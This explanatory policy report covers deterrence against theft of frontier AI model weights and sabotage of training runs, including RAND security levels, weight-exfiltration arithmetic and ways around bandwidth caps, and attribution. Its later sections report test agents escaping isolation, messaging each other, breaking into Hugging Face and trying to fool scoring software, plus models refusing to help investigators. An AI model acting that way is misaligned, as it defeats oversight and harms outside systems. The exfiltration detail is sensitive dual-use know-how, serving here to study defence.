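# Cyberattacks on Frontier AI Infrastructure and Theft of Model Weights as Possible Red Lines

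## What would a red line around frontier AI protect?

In international politics, a red line is an act that a state says or implies it will answer with a serious penalty. Governments have drawn such lines around territory, allies and weapons programs. Researchers and officials now discuss drawing them around frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time and the computing sites that produce them. The lines would cover stealing a model and sabotaging the project that builds it. Possible penalties range from a public accusation to military force.

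*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank ways of protecting AI. A national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets ranked first for importance, ahead of every technical safeguard on the list. It was not among the top six for cost-effectiveness, where an open library of security guidance ranked first. The group was small and hand-picked, so the ranking reflects what insiders want and is not evidence that deterrence would work.

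### Models, weights, training runs and data centers

Frontier AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the network performs well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage, pre-training, in which developers feed the model billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Post-training then refines the model with less computing and more human labor. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

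A training run is the weeks or months of computation that produce a model's weights. "Compute" means the chips and data centers used to train and run AI. A data center is a building or campus that houses the chips and their power supply, cooling and networking.

Training a frontier model produces a file containing its weights. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model and train it further for purposes its developer would refuse. The file does not contain the developer's unpublished methods, code and research findings (known as algorithmic secrets), so a thief who takes only the weights can use the current model but does not gain the means to build its successor.

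Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, so a red line against theft concerns only closed models, whose owners sell access but keep the weights private. A rival can still imitate a closed model without taking its weights by training another model on its outputs, a technique known as distillation.

An attacker can copy, degrade, delay or destroy a target, and which of these does the most harm depends on the target. The main danger to a finished weights file is copying, since deleting it achieves little if the owner keeps backups. A training run is more exposed to gradual damage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes insiders who tamper with weights or training data, and hackers who quietly degrade the training process so that the finished model performs poorly. It compares this sabotage to Stuxnet, the malicious program that wrecked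 more than 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges and that observers widely attribute to the United States and Israel.

Data centers can also be attacked by blunter methods. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang list cyberattacks on chip cooling or nearby power plants, which would visibly halt work, escalating to missile or bomb strikes. In *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets*, Hall (2026) reported that such strikes have already hit data centers in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine.

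Subversion, a further kind of attack, fits none of these verbs well. *AI Integrity* (2026) distinguishes it from sabotage, which makes a model less capable, efficient or reliable. Subversion leaves the model working but gives it a hidden bias, a backdoor or a secret loyalty to someone else. The owner still has the file and may notice nothing wrong with it.

### Why theft and sabotage call for different replies

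If someone steals a copy of a company's model weights, the company can keep serving customers and may not learn of the theft for months. But it loses exclusive access to the model, and its country loses any lead that came from that exclusivity. Sabotage, by contrast, deprives the company of the asset itself, or of the time and money spent on it.

Specialists in cyber conflict already use a version of this distinction. In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, Nye (2017) separates intrusions that copy confidential information from those that disrupt or destroy, and observes that most serious intrusions are espionage. He adds that before any damage occurs, it can be hard to tell whether malicious code is meant for spying or sabotage. This matters for AI because an intruder with enough access to copy weights during a training run may well have enough access to alter them.

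Theft and sabotage differ in what a penalty can achieve. A penalty can't retrieve a copied file, but after a theft a government can try to discourage the next one or make the copy less useful, most plausibly by limiting the thief's access to chips. A government may still be able to stop sabotage in progress, and engineers who catch it early can restart the training run from an older saved version.

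Whether an attack copies model weights or destroys something also affects what response is proportionate. A government that bombed an attacker for copying weights would be using destructive force against an act that destroyed nothing, and it would have trouble persuading its allies that this was justified. Bombing would look much more proportionate if the attacker had burned down a data center with its staff inside.

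Theft of a model that is good enough at hacking or weapons design could do more harm than the loss of the site that trained it. Money can replace a building, but it can't undo the theft if a copy is in hostile hands. The harm from theft would come later, however, and would depend on what the thief chose to do. A government would therefore have to base its response to theft largely on a forecast, whereas after sabotage it could start with the damage already done.

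### The parts of a red line

The American Interest's *Why Red Lines Are a Bad Idea for Dealing with Iran* (2012) defines red lines as acts or situations that "mandate corresponding actions in response". *Crossing the Red Line*, by Robinson, Diehl and Pack, gives two examples. President Obama threatened retaliation if Syria used chemical weapons against rebels in its civil war. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew a line on a chart at the United Nations to mark the stage of uranium enrichment that Iran must not pass, with an implied threat of military action. Both cases involved a forbidden act and a threatened penalty, and both depended on whether the other side believed the penalty would follow, which the speaker could not control.

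Choosing which act to forbid is hard. In *Red Lines in Nuclear Nonproliferation*, Altman and Miller (2017) studied the lines that states draw around nuclear programs, such as enriching uranium, testing a device or building a weapon, and asked which weak points in each line a determined government can exploit while limiting its punishment. There are at least as many places to draw a line around frontier AI. A state could forbid breaking into a developer's network, but foreign intelligence services attempt this constantly, so the state would have to punish them constantly or let the threat lapse. If it forbade only copying a complete weights file, intruders could still steal research secrets without crossing the line. In *Understanding Deterrence*, Michael Mazarr (2021) describes the general tactic of "salami slicing," a long series of small encroachments, none grave enough to justify a major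 response.

According to Mazarr's survey of the research, deterrence depends on whether the would-be attacker believes the threatening state has the capability and will to act, not on whether it actually does. Lawrence Freedman (2021), in *The Evolution of Deterrence Strategy and Research*, the opening chapter of the same book, writes that deterrence works best when the lines are unambiguous, have stood for some time and protect vital interests. Lines around AI would be new, and governments have yet to convince anyone how vital a company's model weights are to them. One much-debated explanation for why threats are credible, which the Modern War Institute at West Point traces to the political scientist James Fearon, is that leaders who back down from public threats suffer political damage, known as an "audience cost".

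Analysts disagree about whether a state's broader record matters. The American Interest argued that shifting red lines over Iran were ruining the credibility of those who drew them, both with Iran and with onlookers. Mazarr reports that later studies have mostly undercut the idea that a state has one general reputation for toughness. Leaders tend to judge whether a state would act in the specific case before them, though its recent dealings with the same adversary can count. If he is right, Chinese officials would learn little about American resolve over model weights from what happened in Syria, and more from how Washington has handled earlier technology theft by China.

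### Deterrence, and attacking first

Deterrence, or discouraging someone from an act, can work by denial or by punishment. Deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed. For AI this means good security around the weights (which RAND, a US research institute, grades from SL1 to SL5), along with backups and spare computing capacity. Deterrence by punishment threatens to penalize the attacker afterwards, and a red line is a threat of this kind. According to Mazarr, most classic studies find denial more reliable, because an attacker can see a defense but must guess whether a defender will carry out a threat that might harm both sides.

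Punishment also requires knowing who attacked, so the threat of it deters attackers only to the extent that they fear being identified. Freedman notes that in the gray area between peace and war, where most cyber operations take place, defenders can build in resilience without knowing who might attack, but they must identify an attacker to punish it. *AI Integrity* judges that states are the most likely to tamper with AI models, and that they are restrained by the risk of getting caught, which could lead to diplomatic consequences and retaliation.

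Threats of sabotage can also deter rivals from seeking dominance in AI. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue, states will disable any rival AI project that seeks dominance, and fear of this deters such projects. A state that carried out this threat would be striking first, and strategists divide first strikes into preemptive and preventive attacks. *Striking First* (Mueller et al., 2006) defines a preemptive attack as one based on the belief that the enemy is about to attack, and its model case is Israel's strike on Egypt in 1967. A preventive attack answers a less immediate threat, usually because the attacker expects the balance of power to shift against it and would rather fight sooner than later. Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor and the 2003 invasion of Iraq were preventive. International law accepts genuine preemption as self-defense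 but usually rejects prevention.

Bombing a data center would be preventive if it were done because the model being trained there might give a rival decisive military power next year. It would be preemptive only if an attack from that site were about to begin.

### The range of penalties

A state does not have to respond to a cyberattack in kind. Nye cites the White House's 2011 cyberspace strategy, in which the United States reserved the right to answer hostile acts by diplomatic, informational, military and economic means.

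| Penalty | What the government does | What the target suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Public blame | Names the state or agency responsible, often jointly with allies | Embarrassment, and a public record that can justify later steps |
| Indictment | Charges individual officers or hackers in its own courts | Risk of arrest abroad for those individuals; seldom a trial |
| Trade blacklisting | Requires a license for sales to named organizations, and can refuse it | Loss of chips, software and equipment |
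| Blocking sanctions | Freezes assets within its reach and bars its banks, firms and citizens from dealing with the target | Loss of funds and of access to much of the financial system |
| Cyber retaliation | Disrupts or damages the target's networks, openly or in secret | Lost data and time, sometimes physical damage |
| Force | Strikes people, equipment or sites | Destruction, deaths and a risk of war |

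The order is rough. Blocking sanctions on a large bank could hurt a country far more than a brief cyberattack on one agency's servers. Strategists call such a list an escalation ladder when they use it to reason about how a conflict grows, but a government can skip steps or take several at once. Unlike most other measures short of force, trade blacklisting reduces the value of stealing an AI model as well as punishing the theft, because it cuts off the supply of chips and a stolen model is useless without them. The effect is weaker if the thief already has plenty of chips.

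### An invented case: the stolen file

Suppose an audit at the leading AI company in Country A finds that someone copied the complete weights of its newest model seven weeks ago. Investigators trace the intrusion to Country B's foreign intelligence service.

A's government has to establish whether the intruders only copied the weights or also tampered with something before it can choose a reply. Engineers need to compare the weights with an older trusted version and look for code left behind in the systems that will train the next model. If they find tampering, A is dealing with sabotage as well as theft, which changes the replies it has to consider.

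A also has to judge how sure it is that B was responsible. Nye treats attribution as a matter of degree, with several audiences to satisfy. A's leaders want high confidence, since a third party might have staged the intrusion to set the two countries against each other, and first impressions can mislead. Many people blamed Russia for the theft of 76 million addresses from the bank JPMorgan Chase until the US Justice Department identified a criminal gang in 2015. B's leaders know what their own service did but not how much A can prove. The public, at home and abroad, has seen no evidence.

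So A must decide how much to reveal. After the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, the US government blamed North Korea but held back its evidence, and many technical experts doubted the accusation. A press leak suggesting that American agencies had access to North Korean networks quieted the doubters, but it also exposed a sensitive source. A could avoid such exposure by warning B privately, but then no other government would learn from the example.

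A then has to decide what it wants. It could demand that B delete the stolen weights. Strategists call this compellence, which means forcing someone to act rather than to refrain from acting. It is very unlikely to work here because nobody can verify that B has kept no copy. A could more realistically try to deter further thefts and limit what B can do with the stolen model. Those aims favor indicting and sanctioning the officers involved, and blacklisting whichever institute is running the model to cut off its supply of chips. Force is hard to justify because nobody has died, and a strike on the data center where B runs the model would leave other copies intact. A strike meant to stop B from using the model in some future attack would be preventive.

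Before acting, A's leaders also need to consider how B will respond and whether they are prepared for the step after that. Their options depend on what they said before the theft. If A had publicly promised blocking sanctions for stealing weights, a milder response would give B reason to take the next warning less seriously. If A had promised nothing, it could choose any response, and B's leaders would expect the same response to another theft.

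## How well are frontier model weights protected, and have any been stolen?

A threat to punish theft matters most where a company's own security fails. Leading AI developers have designed their defenses to keep out criminals, but none has shown that it could stop a determined attack by a major state's intelligence service. As of early December 2026, no developer or government had publicly confirmed that an intruder had stolen the complete weights of a closed frontier model.

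### RAND's five security levels

Most public discussion of weight security uses a scale of five security levels from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report. The team interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. It sorted attackers into five classes by their skill, staff, time, money and existing infrastructure. Each security level is the protection a company would need against the attacker class with the same number.

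| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough upper limit of the attacker's resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
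| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable cyber powers | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

A company at SL3 should be able to stop a gang of professional criminals and many dishonest employees. A leading state agency would probably still get in, even if the company were only an ordinary target.

RAND counted 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Many are familiar from other computer crime, such as exploiting outdated software, tricking employees out of their passwords, or finding a copy of the weights on a less protected machine. Others rely more on people or physical access, such as bribing or blackmailing an engineer, getting an agent hired, compromising a supplier's equipment, or breaking in. The list also includes a military takeover of the site. RAND found that attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods somewhere. Some are cheap. For example,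 a doctored USB cable that sells for $180 can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

For each method, the experts rated from 1 to 5 how likely a single operation by each class of attacker was to succeed against an average technology company with basic security. They judged eight methods infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest. They mostly agreed about the weaker attackers but disagreed much more about the stronger ones, and RAND calls the final scores a rough "center of mass" of opinion. The scale is therefore least certain for states, the attackers a red line would mainly aim to deter.

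### Why a company cannot reach SL5 alone

RAND judged SL5 out of reach for the time being and expected developers to need help from national security agencies to reach it. One reason is that a company can't test its defenses against techniques that only intelligence agencies have seen. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state operations they knew of had never become public. Companies also can't fight off soldiers, and they can't simply disconnect the machines that hold the weights, because commercial models have to stay online for customers.

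Government help would not guarantee that model weights are secure. Several US intelligence agencies are on RAND's list of organizations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

The opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, in The Cipher Brief, calls on US agencies to warn developers about hackers who are targeting them, publish guidance on securing unreleased models, and put one agency in charge of supporting the industry. It argues that without closer contact between agencies and developers, Chinese hackers could come to know more about American companies' unreleased models than US officials do.

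The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, whose first revision appeared in 2026, lays some groundwork for SL5. It describes the level as one that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions. The requirements it proposes are specific to AI data centers. Developers could update them, and they would interfere with research as little as possible. Limiting interference matters because researchers use the weights every day, and a company racing its competitors will be tempted to drop any control that slows that work. Much work also remains between writing the standard and running a data center that meets it.

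### What developers claim

Developers say more about the attackers they plan for than about how well their defenses have held up. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which Anthropic published when it released Claude Opus 4, describes a security standard meant to stop sophisticated attackers outside government, such as organized criminals. Anthropic excluded from its scope both targeted attacks by states and sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who already have, or can obtain, lasting access to systems that handle the weights. The standard is close to SL3 on RAND's scale, but SL3 should also stop some of the insiders that Anthropic excluded.

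Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) recommends RAND's SL2 security level for models that could give substantial help with weapons of mass destruction, and SL4 for models that could automate AI research. These are judgments about how much security a future model would need, so outsiders can't infer from them what Google has in place.

Neither document is an outside audit. The leading developers do not appear to have published independently verified RAND security levels, and none is known to claim SL5.

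### How long it takes to copy a model

RAND noted that the weights of frontier models take up terabytes of storage, which makes copying them easier to notice or prevent.

If a model has a trillion parameters and each is stored in two bytes, its weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Over a connection of 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, an intruder could copy them in about 4.4 hours, which is short enough to finish overnight while the staff are away. At 10 megabits (10 million bits) per second, the same copy would take about 18.5 days.

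A developer can therefore gain more than two weeks by capping the traffic that leaves the machines holding the weights. The cap barely affects customers, because they receive the model's answers and never need the weights. Ten megabits per second is enough to send roughly 200,000 words of plain text a second. A large service may need more than that in total, but any one group of machines needs little. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards included such a limit, which the company said works because the weights are so large.

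A patient or well-placed thief has ways around the cap:

- **Compression.** Storing each parameter in half a byte usually makes a model somewhat worse, but it shrinks the file to 0.5 terabytes and the slow copy to about 4.6 days.
- **Parallel routes.** A thief who controls ten exits, each limited to 10 megabits per second, can copy the full file in under two days.
- **Physical removal.** A pocket-sized drive holds 2 terabytes, and an insider who can connect one to the right machine doesn't need the network at all.

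The cap also gives defenders time to notice a slow, steady leak, but this helps only if someone is watching. According to RAND, most advanced, long-running intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, so a thief could go unnoticed for the 18 days the theft would take.

The large size of model weights helps protect them from theft, but it doesn't protect unpublished methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to these methods and counts 44 ways to steal them. A spy can learn some of these secrets from a short conversation or a glance at a screen, which limits on network traffic wouldn't prevent.

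### The public record of leaks and intrusions

RAND counted one leading model, and possibly a second, as irreversibly leaked by 2024. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and somebody posted the weights online within days. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed version of one of the company's models. In both cases the developer had shared the weights with outsiders, so nobody had to break into its network.

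The known intrusions at developers of closed models exposed information other than model weights. According to The Cipher Brief, someone compromised OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and exposed details of its AI systems' design. Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer whom US prosecutors charged in 2024, took trade secrets.

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours, reaching salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the agents had not reached model weights, source code or conversations. The company accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug bounty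 program, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards. If Anthropic's account is right, either the barrier between its office systems and its weights stopped the agents, or they never tried to get past it. Internal messages could still help a spy work out which employees have access to the weights and how to approach them.

Police arrested an OpenAI engineer the same month on suspicion of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) reported that the company saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. If prosecutors prove the case, it would concern company secrets more than model theft, because a hidden recording device is better suited to capturing research plans than to stealing terabytes of data.

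The recent incident that came closest to weight theft happened at Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for other businesses. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), a Chinese-language news article, reports that Fireworks discovered on October 6 that someone was misusing its internal credentials. The company first said it had found no unauthorized access to customers' models. On October 24, hackers exploited a security incident at one of its cloud suppliers to break into its development machines. By November 10, Fireworks had confirmed that intruders had accessed some customers' secrets and training data, along with incomplete model weights. The article links the attack to criminals who resell stolen access to AI models, but names no leading developer among the victims. The case illustrates two of RAND's warnings, since the attackers came in through a supplier and the first public account of the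 damage was too optimistic.

eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) covers a September advisory in which American agencies alleged that six companies based in China had extracted capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through large-scale distillation, which does not require access to the models' weights.

The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. A thief who sold access to a stolen model would risk discovery, because users could compare its answers with the original's. An intelligence service that kept the model for its own analysts would run much less risk. A victim that discovered a theft might also choose not to disclose it.

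### AI models as attackers

RAND's estimates date from 2024, and attackers have since gained much better tools. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks (cyber ranges) to test whether models can break into them. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that the two OpenAI models had solved its hardest range, Zero Energy, in every completed run. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt.

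GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs without human help, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 worth of computing. Thesis9 cautions that the institute had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

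For weight theft, the missing safeguards matter less than the missing security team. A state that had built or stolen a comparable model could remove the safeguards, but a frontier developer would have people looking for intruders. The machines that hold its weights should also be harder to reach than an ordinary company network, and a successful intruder would still have to move terabytes of data out unnoticed.

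Still, the result complicates the use of a scale that rates attackers partly by how many skilled people they can employ and for how long. If a model can supply the skill for $50, a small gang could attempt operations that would have needed a much larger team in 2024. A company rated at SL3 might then fall below that level without changing anything. RAND said its scores described feasibility at the time and could change substantially. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy result by saying that organizations must reassess their resilience, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

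Developers can use the same models to find and fix their own weaknesses. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may help defenders more than attackers. The document also reports that during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models, running with reduced safeguards, got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. RAND built its classes around human attackers, but a model under test can start inside the developer's network, as an insider does.

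### What the White House Accord covers

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which includes the AI developer xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of voluntary commitments: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor, and oversight by a board committee.

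In December, each company agreed to form its team and hire its auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The companies did not agree on a deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

None of the reported commitments mentions protecting weights from theft. The internal controls are supposed to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Here "cybersecurity" appears to mean the danger that a model will hack something or help someone else do so. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* is likewise about ensuring that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected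 ways". The auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). An auditor could do all of this without checking whether an intruder could copy the weights. A company may choose to include weight security in its January standards, but the Accord does not clearly require it to.

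An executive order of June 2026 describes protecting American intellectual property from adversaries as a goal of AI policy. Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) says that the order highlights the importance of model security and controls on insider risk, but the cooperation it offers developers is voluntary. Developers who sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI are asked to state which attackers their security should stop. The code names insiders and non-state attackers, and developers decide which others to expect. OpenAI now wants governments to require frontier developers to secure the systems they control.

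For now, a red line may have to deter the few governments able to mount operations at the top of RAND's scale, because current security does not stop them. Those governments are also the best at hiding their involvement and the most able to retaliate if punished. Better security would make the threat of punishment less necessary but also more useful. If only a handful of states could have broken in, investigators would start with a short list of suspects, while weak security would add criminal gangs and lone hackers to that list. Monitoring matters just as much, because the victim must notice a theft before any government can punish it.

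## Could a state recognize sabotage of a training run and trace it?

Sabotage of a training run can look like an ordinary fault. Even without an attack, chips regularly fail, runs stop, and finished models turn out slightly worse than their developers hoped. A developer would probably spot a crude attack within hours, but a subtle one could take far longer to find. A government would then still have to show that another state had ordered it.

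### How training runs fail by accident

Large training runs often break down. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, and the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours (*The Ghost in the Datacenter*, 2026). Hardware faults caused 78% of the stoppages. Using Meta's records, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues estimate in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) that a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure every 18 minutes. In most large runs the chips work in step, so one faulty machine halts all of them until the run restarts from a saved copy.

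*L4* (2025) examined 428 failure reports from a large cloud provider and found that hardware faults and user errors were the main causes, and that diagnosing the failures took a great deal of time and labor. Some failures leave no broken part to examine. According to *Leto* (2026), engineers at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, fixed 22.7% of the failures in 19 large training jobs just by restarting on the same hardware.

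The accident that most resembles covert sabotage is silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong answer without reporting an error. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports Google's estimate that this happened every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. In a Meta job on about 32,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues counted 37 interruptions from silent corruption and other numerical errors. They traced all 37 to seven servers, but the investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case, the only visible sign was that 32 of the model's 2 trillion parameters had jumped in size.

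Engineers can't easily check a training run for sabotage by repeating it, because the results can differ even without tampering. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the total depends slightly on the order of addition, which can change from run to run. To get identical results, Meta's engineers had to switch off several features that speed up training, and they did this only for tests on single servers. Few developers would pay for a full run twice, so when a model disappoints, they have no untampered version to compare it with. Poor data or a bad design choice could explain the shortfall as well as sabotage could.

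### How much a saboteur could hide

At one failure every 18 minutes, a cluster has 80 failures a day. If failures occur independently, the daily count typically varies by about nine through chance alone, so five extra failures would pass unnoticed on any given day. Five extra failures every day would add 300 over 60 days to an expected 4,800. That is well above the variation of about 70 expected from chance, and a careful analyst would notice it if the normal failure rate were steady. But the normal rate changes during training. At Meta, faults in one class of component went from negligible to 18% of all interruptions between one version of the job and the next, and a bug in the storage drives' software caused another rise.

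The saboteur would gain little, though. Each failure at this scale takes about ten minutes to recover from, so five extra failures a day would lengthen a 60-day run by about five days. The faster recovery method that Salpekar and colleagues propose would reduce the delay to less than a day. To do serious damage by crashing machines, an attacker would have to cause enough failures to prompt an investigation.

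Quietly corrupting the run could do more harm for the same number of intrusions, and there is weaker evidence that a state would detect it. ByteDance's monitoring software looks for sudden spikes in the measures of training progress, but *The Ghost in the Datacenter* points out that a spike appears only after the corruption has begun. A change too small to cause a spike might go unnoticed until engineers tested the finished model, and they might miss it even then.

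Meta's engineers tested their tool for finding faulty machines by deliberately causing about 1,500 failures, and it picked out the right server 97.8% of the time. A tool like this doesn't explain the fault, so to find out whether somebody caused it, investigators need other evidence, such as unexplained logins, altered code or training data that no longer matches a trusted copy.

### From a fault to a culprit

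Before punishing anyone, a government must establish that an attack took place, who carried it out, who ordered it, and what they meant to achieve. Evidence for one of these may not help establish the next. Altered code can prove an attack without showing who altered it. Tracing the attack to a company's servers doesn't show whether the company acted for its government, for itself, or by mistake, or whether criminals used the servers without its knowledge. Doubts also accumulate, so investigators who are 90% sure of each of the four answers, given the ones before it, are only about 66% sure of the whole accusation.

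Intent is especially hard to judge because spies and saboteurs need much the same access to a training run, such as an account with broad privileges and a way to get back in. The victim might also find the intruder months before either operation was complete.

Investigators sometimes infer intent from the choice of target. In February 2024, American agencies said that a Chinese hacking group known as Volt Typhoon had broken into the networks of American energy, water and transport operators so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. China denied involvement. The agencies based their judgment partly on the group's targets and behavior, which they said did not fit ordinary espionage. The same reasoning wouldn't help at a frontier AI data center, because both spies and saboteurs have reason to target it. A government that feared a surprise attack could easily mistake espionage for sabotage,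 and might retaliate by disabling the AI project of the spy's country.

### Stuxnet

The closest precedent for covert sabotage of a strategic technology project is Stuxnet, the program that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed to separate out the form that reactors and bombs use. Stuxnet took over the industrial controllers that ran the centrifuges. An early version interfered with valves to raise the gas pressure, and a later one made the rotors spin too fast and then too slowly. Meanwhile, the program showed operators readings it had recorded during normal operation.

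Ralph Langner, a German control-systems specialist, argued in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that the attackers could have destroyed many more machines at once but chose gradual damage to stay hidden. The plant's poor reliability helped them. Kim Zetter's *Countdown to Zero Day* (2014) reports that Iran normally replaced up to a tenth of its centrifuges each year. David Sanger reported in The New York Times in 2012 that the planners expected Iranian engineers to blame bad parts, bad engineering or their own incompetence.

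The security company Symantec later found that a version of the program was in circulation by November 2007. A small Belarusian antivirus firm discovered it only in June 2010, after it had spread far beyond Natanz, and outside researchers needed several more months to determine that it was built to attack centrifuges. The operation may therefore have gone unrecognized for more than two and a half years. The program was discovered chiefly because it spread to other computers, not because machines broke.

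Estimates of Stuxnet's effect differ widely. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that tracks nuclear programs, judged in 2010 that it may have destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 installed centrifuges. Sanger reported that Obama administration officials put the setback at 18 months to two years, an estimate some experts doubted. Ivanka Barzashka (2013) argued in the RUSI Journal that the effect was small, because Iran's enrichment capacity kept growing and the attack alerted it to weaknesses it could fix. If the attackers' own side couldn't agree on how well the sabotage had worked, Iran would have struggled to judge what response was proportionate.

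Iran at first played down the attack. In November 2010, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that hostile software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. Iran replaced the machines and expanded the plant, and it did not respond with open force. It also invested in hacking. US officials blamed Iran for the virus that wiped about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco in August 2012, and in 2016 American prosecutors charged seven Iranians over attacks that flooded US banks' websites with traffic. Many analysts see these attacks as partly retaliation for Stuxnet, but Iran also had grievances over sanctions and another attack, on its oil ministry. Neither the United States nor Israel has officially admitted responsibility for Stuxnet.

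AI developers have some advantages over the engineers at Natanz. Meta's diagnostic system collects data from every chip every 5 to 20 seconds, and a developer can restart training from a saved copy, while the engineers could not restore a shattered centrifuge rotor. But these advantages depend on accurate records, and Stuxnet worked partly by falsifying such records.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

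In July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion by an autonomous system of AI agents, with no human attacker. The agents had run many thousands of actions over a weekend. Many specialists would have guessed that a state or a criminal gang was responsible. The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but didn't know which model had powered the agents.

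The agents belonged to OpenAI and had escaped from its internal tests of hacking ability. METR, an independent evaluator, spent six days at the company. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that the test's designers had unintentionally made impossible. OpenAI (2026) said at first that the models were trying to get the test's solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring software worked so they could fool it. Even with the developer's help, investigators had to revise the first account of the motive.

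According to OpenAI's technical report, its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to examine its own agents, and the next day it found Hugging Face passwords in files they had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those passwords and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The two companies traced the attack by comparing their findings.

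OpenAI had missed earlier signs. On June 27 a security tool flagged unusual activity, which staff linked to the hacking test and saw no need to stop. On July 4 the agents' activity knocked out an internal software service. A developer that saw such an outage during an important training run might suspect a foreign intruder before it suspected its own models.

Safeguards on American AI companies' models also slowed the investigation at Hugging Face. The models refused to analyze the attack commands because the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from a hacker. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) notes that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own machines. With it, Hugging Face did in hours what would usually take days.

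### The Medicare breach

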